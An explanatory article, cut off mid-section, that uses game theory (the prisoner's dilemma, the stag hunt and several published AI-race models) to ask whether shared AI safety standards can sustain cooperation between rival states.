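# Can international AI standards and shared best practices produce a cooperative Nash equilibrium among competing states?

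## What would it mean for safety to be an equilibrium among rival states?

International AI standards are documents in which experts from many countries agree on how to build, test or manage AI systems. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish them, and they are voluntary unless a law, contract or treaty makes them compulsory. Most standards exist to help trade. A more ambitious idea in AI governance is that common standards, along with published safety practices that are cheap and easy to follow, could keep rival states from racing each other to build dangerous systems. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, makes this case.

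Careful AI development takes time and money. A state that tests its systems thoroughly and holds back the ones that fail may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Each state therefore has a reason to cut corners, even if all of them would prefer a world where everyone took care. No world government can force them to behave, so any agreement has to be one that each state wants to keep.

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The mathematician John Nash defined it in 1950. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain that a set of choices is an equilibrium if all the players could announce their choices at once and none would want to reconsider. An agreement to play an equilibrium therefore enforces itself, because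 each player wants to keep it as long as the others do. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome, as when two states race recklessly, each because the other does.

Each state can choose Safe, which means developing AI with the agreed precautions, or Fast, which means skipping them to gain speed. A cooperative equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every state chooses Safe. A safety standard is in effect advice to all states to choose Safe. Holt and Roth point out that when advice to all players isn't an equilibrium, some player would do better by ignoring it while everyone else follows it.

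Holt and Roth's example is the market for law clerks in the United States. Federal appellate judges hired earlier and earlier to get ahead of one another, until they were making offers to law students two years before the job began, based on first-year grades. Almost everyone thought this was bad. The judges tried a moratorium on hiring, which ended in September 2003, but Holt and Roth predicted that it wouldn't be enough because each judge still had the same reason to hire before the others. American hospitals once had a similar problem with medical students and solved it with a clearinghouse. Under its current rules, each applicant does best by ranking the jobs honestly. Both remedies are common rules, but the clearinghouse works because it changed what people stood to gain.

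### What the proposal asks standards to do

A best practice is a published method for doing something safely that anyone may choose to follow. An international standard is more formal. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here doesn't require unanimity. Approval gives other institutions a specific document to refer to, though it doesn't make the document law. A regulator can more easily require carmakers to meet ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, than require them to follow the current practice of the better engineers.

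Shared best practices can grow into international standards. Adobe handed its PDF format to ISO, and the C programming language began at Bell Laboratories before ISO adopted it. Cihon imagines a similar path for AI safety. Researchers would complete a checklist of current best practices before starting a project, giving a precise specification, the measures they have taken to make the system robust, and how they will check it. Later versions could add outside certification. For projects that a companion standard defines as high-risk, certification might eventually include real-time monitoring of how researchers use large amounts of computing hardware. The early steps are easy, but real-time monitoring would be a serious intrusion into a rival's laboratories.

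Cihon expects standards to help in several ways. One is just their content, because a standard can carry a safe procedure to laboratories that would never have devised it. He also expects them to build trust between states. Standards bodies give opposing sides a place to settle technical disagreements, and a modest agreement on definitions or measurements can support a stronger one later, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did for the Montreal Protocol. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard also tells outsiders something about its practices without publishing its research. (He thinks standards would make AI development more efficient too, and he acknowledges that some people will see this as fuel for the race. His answer is that safety standards and greater trust can offset it.)

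Cihon thinks existing institutions can enforce standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member states to base their technical regulations on international standards where effective and appropriate ones exist. Governments can also make a standard compulsory by law, and both governments and multinational companies can demand it of their suppliers. When one large market makes a standard compulsory, a multinational may find it cheapest to comply everywhere, which gives it a reason to lobby for the same law abroad so that local competitors bear the same costs. DuPont did this after the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals.

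Firms will sometimes pay large sums to meet a voluntary standard. Cihon reports that ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying a single facility can cost more than $100,000. He adds that ISO 14001 hasn't solved the larger environmental problems, and he doesn't expect AI standards to be a complete solution either.

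The trade rules are weaker than they first appear. States have resolved few disputes under the agreement on technical barriers to trade. The agreement doesn't require states to regulate anything, and by Cihon's account it lets them depart from international standards when urgent national security problems arise. That exception is a large gap, because rival states treat AI as a security matter. The agreement also covers only products and related processes, so it doesn't apply to fundamental research.

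This last gap is part of a more general limit. Cihon concedes that market forces do not spread standards for fundamental research. He distinguishes two kinds of standard. Companies adopt network standards, such as Wi-Fi, voluntarily because these are useful when others have adopted them too. Enforced standards, such as pollution rules, burden the adopter for the benefit of outsiders, so each company would do better to let the others comply, and an institution has to enforce them. A customer, regulator or importer can do this by refusing a product, but fundamental research offers no product to refuse. The further an activity is from an ordinary sale, the less pressure anyone can put on it, and Cihon knew of no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research. Yet if states race to build the most capable systems, much of the racing will happen in research, before there is anything to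 sell.

### A game between two states

Whether Safe can be an equilibrium depends on how much each state values each outcome. Suppose two states choose at the same time, neither seeing the other's choice. Let c be the cost of the precautions. Each state's payoff is as follows.

| A state's own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 − c | 3 − c |
| Fast | 9 | 4 |

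The numbers are illustrative. If both states choose Safe, each gets a safe technology worth 10, minus the cost of its precautions, c. If one state goes Fast while its rival stays Safe, the Fast state gains a lead but risks an accident with its own system, for a payoff of 9. The Safe state falls behind, faces the danger its rival has created and still bears the cost of its own precautions, which leaves it with 3 − c. If both go Fast, neither gains a lead and both face the danger, so each gets 4.

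Suppose first that precautions are expensive, with c = 2. If the rival chooses Safe, a state gets 8 from Safe and 9 from Fast. If the rival chooses Fast, it gets 1 from Safe and 4 from Fast. Fast is better either way, so both states choose it and get 4, when they could have had 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) identifies the game by the order of its payoffs, from highest to lowest: cheating a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being the only cooperator. Here those payoffs are 9, 8, 4 and 1. Mutual Fast is the only equilibrium, so even if both states announced that they would follow a safety standard, each would gain by switching to Fast.

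Now suppose precautions reduce a state's payoff by only c = 0.5, with everything else unchanged. Mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium, because each state gets 9.5 and would get only 9 by switching to Fast. Mutual Fast is still an equilibrium too, because a state that is Safe against a Fast rival gets 2.5 and would get 4 by going Fast as well. This is a stag hunt, a game in which both outcomes are equilibria and both players prefer mutual Safe. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Because each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, the game is also called an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

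In the simplest stag hunt, a hunter who goes after hare does equally well whatever the other hunter does. Here, a state that goes Fast gets 9 if its rival is Safe but only 4 if its rival is Fast. *The Stag Hunt*, a book by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, allows for this variation if the effect is small, and 5 points isn't small. The encyclopedia's definition has no such condition, so the game still counts as a stag hunt. The gap matters in practice because even a state that fully intends to go Fast would like its rival to believe in the standard and choose Safe.

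How sure does a state have to be of its rival before Safe makes sense? Let p be the probability it gives to the rival choosing Safe. Its average payoff from each option is:

- Safe: p(10 − c) + (1 − p)(3 − c) = 3 − c + 7p
- Fast: 9p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 5p

Safe is at least as good as Fast when 3 − c + 7p is at least 4 + 5p, which simplifies to p ≥ (1 + c)/2. The right-hand side is the required confidence, the lowest probability a state must assign to its rival choosing Safe for Safe to be its own best choice. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the same comparison for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* and refer to minimum trust thresholds. The algebra is the same whether the players are companies or states.

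| Cost c | Both Safe | Fast against Safe | Safe against Fast | Both Fast | Equilibria | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 4 | mutual Fast | out of reach |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 4 | mutual Safe, mutual Fast | 75% |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 4 | mutual Safe, mutual Fast | 50% |

At c = 2 the formula gives 150%, so no amount of trust is enough. The switch between the two games comes at c = 1. Below that point, less burdensome precautions steadily reduce the trust a state needs. At c = 0.5 it must still be at least 75% sure of its rival, which is a lot of trust to place in an adversary.

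The bottom row shows that easy safety practices may not be enough. Even when precautions cost nothing, a state still needs 50% confidence, and mutual Fast is still an equilibrium because a state that switches to Safe on its own drops from 4 to 3. That drop is the position it loses by being careful when its rival isn't. Lowering c would eliminate the bad equilibrium only if c fell below −1. The precautions would then have to bring each state a benefit worth more than 1 point, perhaps by making its systems more reliable and so more useful.

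Uncertainty about each other's choices is another reason two states might not drift towards the better equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a player who has no idea what the other will do and so treats both options as equally likely. Such a player should pick Fast whenever the two Fast payoffs add up to more than the two Safe payoffs. Here the Fast payoffs add up to 13 and the Safe payoffs to 13 − 2c, so a state this uncertain about its rival should go Fast if safety lowers its payoffs at all.

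For both states to choose Safe, precautions must also place only a small burden on each. Suppose precautions reduce one state's payoff by 0.5 and the other's by 2. The second state chooses Fast whatever the first does. The first would choose Safe if it expected the second to do the same, but if it knows its rival's payoffs, it expects Fast and chooses Fast too. Both end up with 4, just as they would if the burden were large for both. A standard would have this problem if only rich or technically advanced states could meet it with little loss.

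The most questionable assumption here is that the 10 is bigger than the 9, which means that if safety were free, a state would rather share a safe technology with its rival than hold a risky lead. If the lead were worth 11, Fast would be the better reply to a Safe rival even at c = 0, and no reduction in the cost of safety could produce a cooperative equilibrium. Many people think governments do value a lead in AI that highly, and formal models of the AI race differ on when they would be right to.

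### How this differs from a fight over whose standard wins

People often picture disagreement over standards as a different problem, in which states want a common rule but each prefers its own. Suppose two states must each choose rule A or rule B for how their equipment communicates. If they choose different rules, the equipment doesn't work together and each gets 0. If both choose A, the first state gets 10 and the second gets 7, perhaps because the first state's companies own the patents. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes. Cihon describes the making of the 5G mobile standard in much these terms, with gains for all sides and larger gains for some.

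This kind of quarrel can be bitter, but once it is settled nobody wants to cheat. A state that accepts rule A and secretly uses rule B ends up with equipment that doesn't work. It doesn't need to inspect its rival either, because a mismatch shows up as soon as the two systems are connected. By contrast, a state that secretly drops its safety precautions may gain from doing so, and its rival may not find out for a long time. The success of Wi-Fi or the standard shipping container is therefore rather weak evidence about whether rivals would keep to a safety standard.

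Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in such games. They match capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and standard-setting to coordination games, including the battle of the sexes. But one risk can fit several games. When they had a language model decide which of six simple games could describe each of 604 AI risks, the average risk fitted about three. An international safety standard will probably involve more than one game as well. States first have to agree on whose tests and definitions to use, which is a battle of the sexes. Even after they agree, each state still has to decide whether to follow them.

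### Four ways a standard might act

In the two-state game, a standard could move states towards Safe in four ways. It could reduce what states give up by choosing Safe, change what they expect of each other, make their conduct visible, or attach penalties to going Fast.

Best practices most directly lower the cost of safety, c in the game, because a laboratory can copy a tested procedure instead of inventing one. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research on safety problems partly for a similar reason: sharing solutions reduces both what a company risks by being careful and what it gains by being careless. A large enough reduction in c turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Lowering c isn't sufficient, though, because the 50% remains even when safety is free.

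Changing expectations changes p, not the payoffs. If a standard leads each state to think it more likely that the other will be Safe, a state stuck at 60% might get past the 75% it needs. Trust can also reinforce itself, as Askell and colleagues note, since a state that sees its rival becoming more trusting has reason to trust it more (and distrust can build in the same way). But expectations help only when c is below 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that is certain its rival will be Safe still does best by defecting, which gets it 9.

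A standard can make conduct visible by defining what counts as Safe. In practice, caution comes in degrees, and Askell and colleagues warn that vague agreements may leave no clear line between keeping a promise and breaking it. A written requirement to run certain tests before release gives outsiders something specific to look for. Visibility matters most when states face each other repeatedly. A state that expects its rival to notice and respond can't count on the payoff of 9 from going Fast, because its payoff may soon fall to 4. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore come to resemble a stag hunt. States still need verification, the means by which one state checks whether another keeps to an agreed rule.

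Penalties change the payoffs directly. If a state incurs a penalty f for going Fast, whatever its rival does, the required confidence becomes (1 + c − f)/2. With expensive precautions, c = 2, a penalty of 1.5 lowers it to 75%, the same as with cheap precautions. A penalty above 3 makes Safe the best choice even against a Fast rival, so mutual Fast is no longer an equilibrium. None of the other three can eliminate that equilibrium unless the precautions are a net benefit to the state that takes them.

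But somebody has to impose the penalty. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes in which American industries regulate themselves, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme higher, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions. Two rival states have no such regulator above them, so any penalty has to come from the states themselves, their allies or the markets they want to sell in.

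## Which game are states playing when they compete in AI?

Whether two rival states can keep to a safety standard without a regulator above them depends on which game they are playing. In a stag hunt, a standard that creates enough trust may be all they need, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a shared rule fails without enforcement, however much they trust each other.

Nobody can observe the payoffs yet, since both the prize and the danger lie in the future, so researchers build models to work out which assumptions lead to which game. Most models concern a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the mental work that people do, or to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far surpass people at it. The danger is usually that the builders lose control of the system.

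### A race in which cutting corners pays

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins, where the score is capability minus safety level. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

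A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose e = 1 and µ = 2, so that skill can matter more than cutting corners. With two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With five teams, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67% respectively.

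More teams raise the risk because each has less to lose by cutting safety. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But its own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and with five teams it wins only one time in five. However, if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

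Knowledge is dangerous because it tells teams when caution will cost them the race. A team that learns it is weak knows that it can win only by taking risks. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With a close rival behind it, it drops nearly all its precautions. (Knowing about rivals isn't always worse than knowing only about oneself. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private.)

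Even bitter enemies can therefore have a cooperative equilibrium in this model, as the two teams with no information do. But the model assumes that teams don't watch and respond to each other over time, that they all feel the same enmity, and that they can't make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could help. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the model doesn't explain why anyone invests in the race. For rival states, the biggest limitation is probably that a single number, e, represents both how much a team minds losing and how that compares with a disaster. The model therefore treats a government that dreads a foreign victory, but dreads human extinction far more, the same as one that hardly minds losing.

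### Weighing the prize against the catastrophe

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give defeat and disaster separate values. Their two states are a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races to ASI (Fast) or pauses (Safe). Four variables determine what each should do:

- **The capability gap** is the frontrunner's lead, from 0 upwards.
- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
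- **The cost of uncontrolled ASI**, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Uncertainty** is about whether anyone can build ASI and what it would take. The more of it there is, the less a small lead counts.

In the model, a race carries a 15% chance that the winner loses control of its system, and a pause carries none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave disasters on roughly that scale at least a 10% chance. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. None of these figures measures how much riskier racing is than pausing, which is the quantity used in the model.

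The variables determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma and other games, the only equilibrium is for both states to race. In Trust, the states play a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause because a catastrophe would be so bad. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to catch up.

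The formulas in the paper's appendix show how bad a loss of control must be for cooperation to work.

| Situation | Mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium at | Mutual Safe becomes the only equilibrium at |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Same, but a winner's advantage of 0.7 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| Same as the top row, but uncertainty of 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
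| Same as the top row, but a capability gap of 0.2 | C = 3.6 | C = 3.6 |
| Same as the top row, but a 5% risk from racing | C = 2.9 | C = 5.2 |

Equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race have a cooperative equilibrium once losing control of AI is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That threshold is low if losing control could mean extinction. But all of them developing AI fast also remains an equilibrium until that ratio reaches 8.9, so between the two thresholds cooperation depends on the states trusting each other. A smaller prize for winning or more uncertainty about artificial superintelligence lowers both thresholds.

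The effect of a capability gap depends on C. Racing is worth 0.15 in capability to a state whose rival pauses, so the laggard cannot quite close a gap of 0.2 by racing. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the result is Subversion, and a voluntary standard would bind only the state already ahead. Above 3.6, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. The bad equilibrium therefore disappears at a much lower C than it does between equals.

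In the bottom row, where the risk is 5% rather than 15%, catastrophe has to be nearly twice as bad before cooperation is possible. The risk figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so lowering the risk also lowers the reward from racing. A state that could gain a lot of speed by taking a small risk would be harder to restrain than these figures suggest.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model has only two states, which choose only once and both know how harmful losing control would really be. They expect additional states to make a pause harder. Letting the states choose repeatedly could also change the results.

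### A race in which the players can react

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a game between two profit-maximising firms, each of which can change its speed at any moment in response to the other. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

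A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. Its rate of arrival, the hazard, tends to rise with the distance between the two. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Firms that have passed the threshold stay in danger even if they stop advancing, until safety catches up. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is greater than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

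Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed g, which involves no risk. If they are moderately above it, they pause. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to slow down and let it. (A leader far above the threshold may prefer to go on racing.)

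Which patterns are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| In between | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| More than (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

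The two cutoffs come from the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. Slowing from full speed to g costs it (1 − g)α. If its rival also slows down, the firm regains (1 − g)β, because the rival's progress was hurting it. The net cost of slowing together is therefore (1 − g)(α − β), and pacing beats racing when the hazard it avoids exceeds this. A leader whose rival will race regardless regains nothing, so it slows down only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

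Between the cutoffs, the firms' game is very like a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of current profit, two equal firms can expect 0.40 in total if they pace and about 0.345 if they race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 rather than 0.345, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going.

If states care mostly about their relative position, so that β is almost as large as α, the lower cutoff falls nearly to zero, because a pause that holds both back equally hurts neither much. The upper cutoff doesn't move. Oddly, intense rivalry would thus make a cooperative equilibrium possible at lower levels of danger without making it any easier to leave the race. By contrast, greater enmity can only make things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

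Shared safety practices correspond most closely to a higher g, since they help safety research keep up. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers both cutoffs to a fifth of what they were. When safety research moves fast, a racing firm moves only slightly faster than a pacing one, so it has less to gain from racing. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous and therefore more attractive, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that overall it never makes pacing harder to sustain.

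Faster safety progress doesn't necessarily eliminate the racing equilibrium. As g approaches 1, racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, the benefit and danger of racing shrink together, and racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1. But if crossing the threshold immediately brings a fixed hazard, fast enough safety progress does eliminate the racing equilibrium. So it matters to anyone writing a standard whether AI becomes dangerous gradually or all at once.

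Firms also can't see everything their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, after a lag of length L. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival may then start racing but can never close the gap. The longer the lag, the more a firm gains by cheating.

Pacing can be sustained with a longer lag when the danger is greater. With the same profit figures, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the model's formula allows a lag of about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Pacing can't be sustained below the lower hazard cutoff, however short the lag, while above the upper cutoff it can be sustained with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators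 follow their internal progress, which would in effect shorten the lag.

This seems to contradict the finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous. The difference is that Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once. Learning that a rival is close only tells them how much safety they need to give up, and they can't promise to slow down if it does. When players can respond to each other, seeing a rival's progress also lets each punish the other for speeding up. (What states would need to see, and how well, is a problem for models of checking compliance.)

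### Standards for care and standards for speed

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model control only their speed, but most real AI safety standards cover tests, documentation and risk management. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of AI companies to compare rules on speed with rules on these safety practices.

Each company in the example has an incentive to go too fast because it wants to win the commercial prize and bears only part of the extra danger its speed creates. When three companies race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe in the example is 75%. Requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% would lower that chance to 54%. A common limit on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable would lower it to 4%.

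These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and shouldn't be treated as forecasts, but the reasoning behind them applies more generally. A safety requirement that doesn't limit speed makes each company less dangerous without reducing what it gains by arriving first. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it wouldn't slow the race.

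A company that slows down alone also does little good, because its rivals slow down only partly and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. If states behave similarly, a standard that only the cautious ones adopt will be a poor substitute for one that binds them all.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states face a trust dilemma. They borrow their assumptions from people who want the United States to race: artificial superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

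Katzke and Futerman then point out that racing would be dangerous if this were true. A state that expected to be at its enemy's mercy might attack the enemy's data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat any army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could take over their own country. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds ASI, and should race only if it thinks the other will.

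They illustrate this with a game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes clear which game they mean.) In this game, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine (11%) chance that the other will too. They therefore think that compliance checks could be far from perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement.

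However, one of the paper's examples suggests a very different figure. In it, the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival would build, unless it was more than 90% confident that China would hold back. The 11% figure comes from assuming that mutual restraint is worth five times as much as any other outcome, and the paper does not establish that states value it so highly.

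A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a simple model to find where one game turns into the other. If nobody builds ASI, both sides get 0. If one side builds it, that side either wins or causes "doom", which is equally bad for everyone. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. A side whose rival has paused should pause too if the chance of doom is high enough to outweigh the prize. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

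Surprisingly, it makes no difference to the switch how bad it is to lose. If the rival has paused, there's no race to lose. This is a good reply to people who say that China winning would be so terrible that cooperation is impossible. But fear of losing still matters, because it raises the required confidence. With doom nine times as bad as winning is good, the payoffs in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* give these figures:

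| Chance of doom | Required confidence if losing is as bad as winning is good | Required confidence if losing is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | out of reach | out of reach |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

So showing that the race is a stag hunt doesn't show that states will cooperate. If the payoffs only just make it a stag hunt, a state still needs to be almost certain that its rival will cooperate before cooperating is its own best choice.

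The RAND report by Abraham and colleagues is the more pessimistic one. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one will develop AGI. Accelerating means giving less attention to risk. When the benefits of being first are greater than the perceived risks, both countries are more likely to accelerate. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues think incentives will favour acceleration until the dangers are common knowledge, meaning that each country knows about them and knows that the other does too. Root (2026) also suggests, in another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that cooperation could become possible once a model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

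The two sides therefore disagree less about game theory than about the numbers, including the size of the prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews doubts about that prize. A decisive military advantage may be impossible, since nuclear powers could find countermeasures and spies could steal the technology. A smaller prize makes racing less attractive, but it also weakens Katzke and Futerman's case, because a state that isn't about to lose everything has no reason to start a war over its rival's data centres. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are optimistic about controlling ASI projects, which they expect to be large and easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

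The other number is the risk, which seems to favor the trust dilemma, at least for ASI. Anyone who thinks that a race carries a 10% chance of extinction, and that extinction is much more than nine times as bad as winning is good, isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, though someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may well be. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that the prize could be as large as the loss, because the winner might shape the whole future according to its own values. In that case, the race would stop being a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of extinction reached 50%. Few governments seem likely to value winning that highly, but some might.

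### What the states themselves believe

Governments act on the risks they perceive, which may have little to do with the real ones. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates, but they think perceived risk is rising. They cite open letters from AI researchers, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments founded afterwards. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and a new institute shows only that a government takes the danger somewhat seriously, not that it is willing to give up a lead.

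Rendall and colleagues see less encouraging signs in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. But the government has loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

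Some argue that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. Some of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that benefit from it. But China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing, as one would expect in a stag hunt.

Even clear evidence that states are racing wouldn't show which game they are playing, because mutual Fast is an equilibrium in both. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. An official in a stag hunt could reason this way too, if they expected the rival to race. To tell the games apart, we would need to know what the same official would do if the rival had credibly stopped.

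Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect many to do. That could make them less eager to race for it or go to war over it. But they would still compete for the ordinary economic and military benefits of AI, and with little fear of catastrophe they would see few reasons to hold back. The worst case is a government that thinks superintelligence is worth racing for but doubts that it is dangerous.

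One government that thinks the danger is small is enough to start a race. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9. A state that sees a 20% chance of doom should choose Safe if it is even 44% sure that its rival will. But if it knows that its rival puts the chance at 5%, it should expect the rival to go Fast even if both have signed the same standard. Here, agreeing on how to measure the danger would do more for cooperation than making the precautions slightly less burdensome.

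## If safe practice is cheap and easy, will every state adopt it?

Most of the games so far have had two players, but standards bodies write for dozens of countries. In a large group, each member is tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying the safety that others' precautions provide without paying for its own. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* why this could be a problem for AI. Whoever takes a precaution bears the cost, while the whole world shares the benefit, so states and companies may spend too little on safety, much as they do on protecting the climate. Cheap precautions weaken the temptation to free-ride, but whether they weaken it enough depends on how many states have to take them.

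### A model of voluntary guidelines

A 2019 survey found at least 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) ask when anyone would follow such guidelines. The players in their model are AI researchers, divided into groups such as laboratories or university departments.

Each researcher starts with an endowment, b, and decides whether to follow the guideline. Following it costs a share c of the endowment, perhaps in extra work or in lucrative projects turned down. The guideline succeeds if the proportion of the group that follows it reaches a threshold, p*. If it fails, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their endowment, including those who followed it. The average payoffs are:

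| A researcher's choice | Enough members follow | Too few members follow |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the guideline | b(1 − c) | b(1 − c − rm) |
| Ignore it | b | b(1 − rm) |

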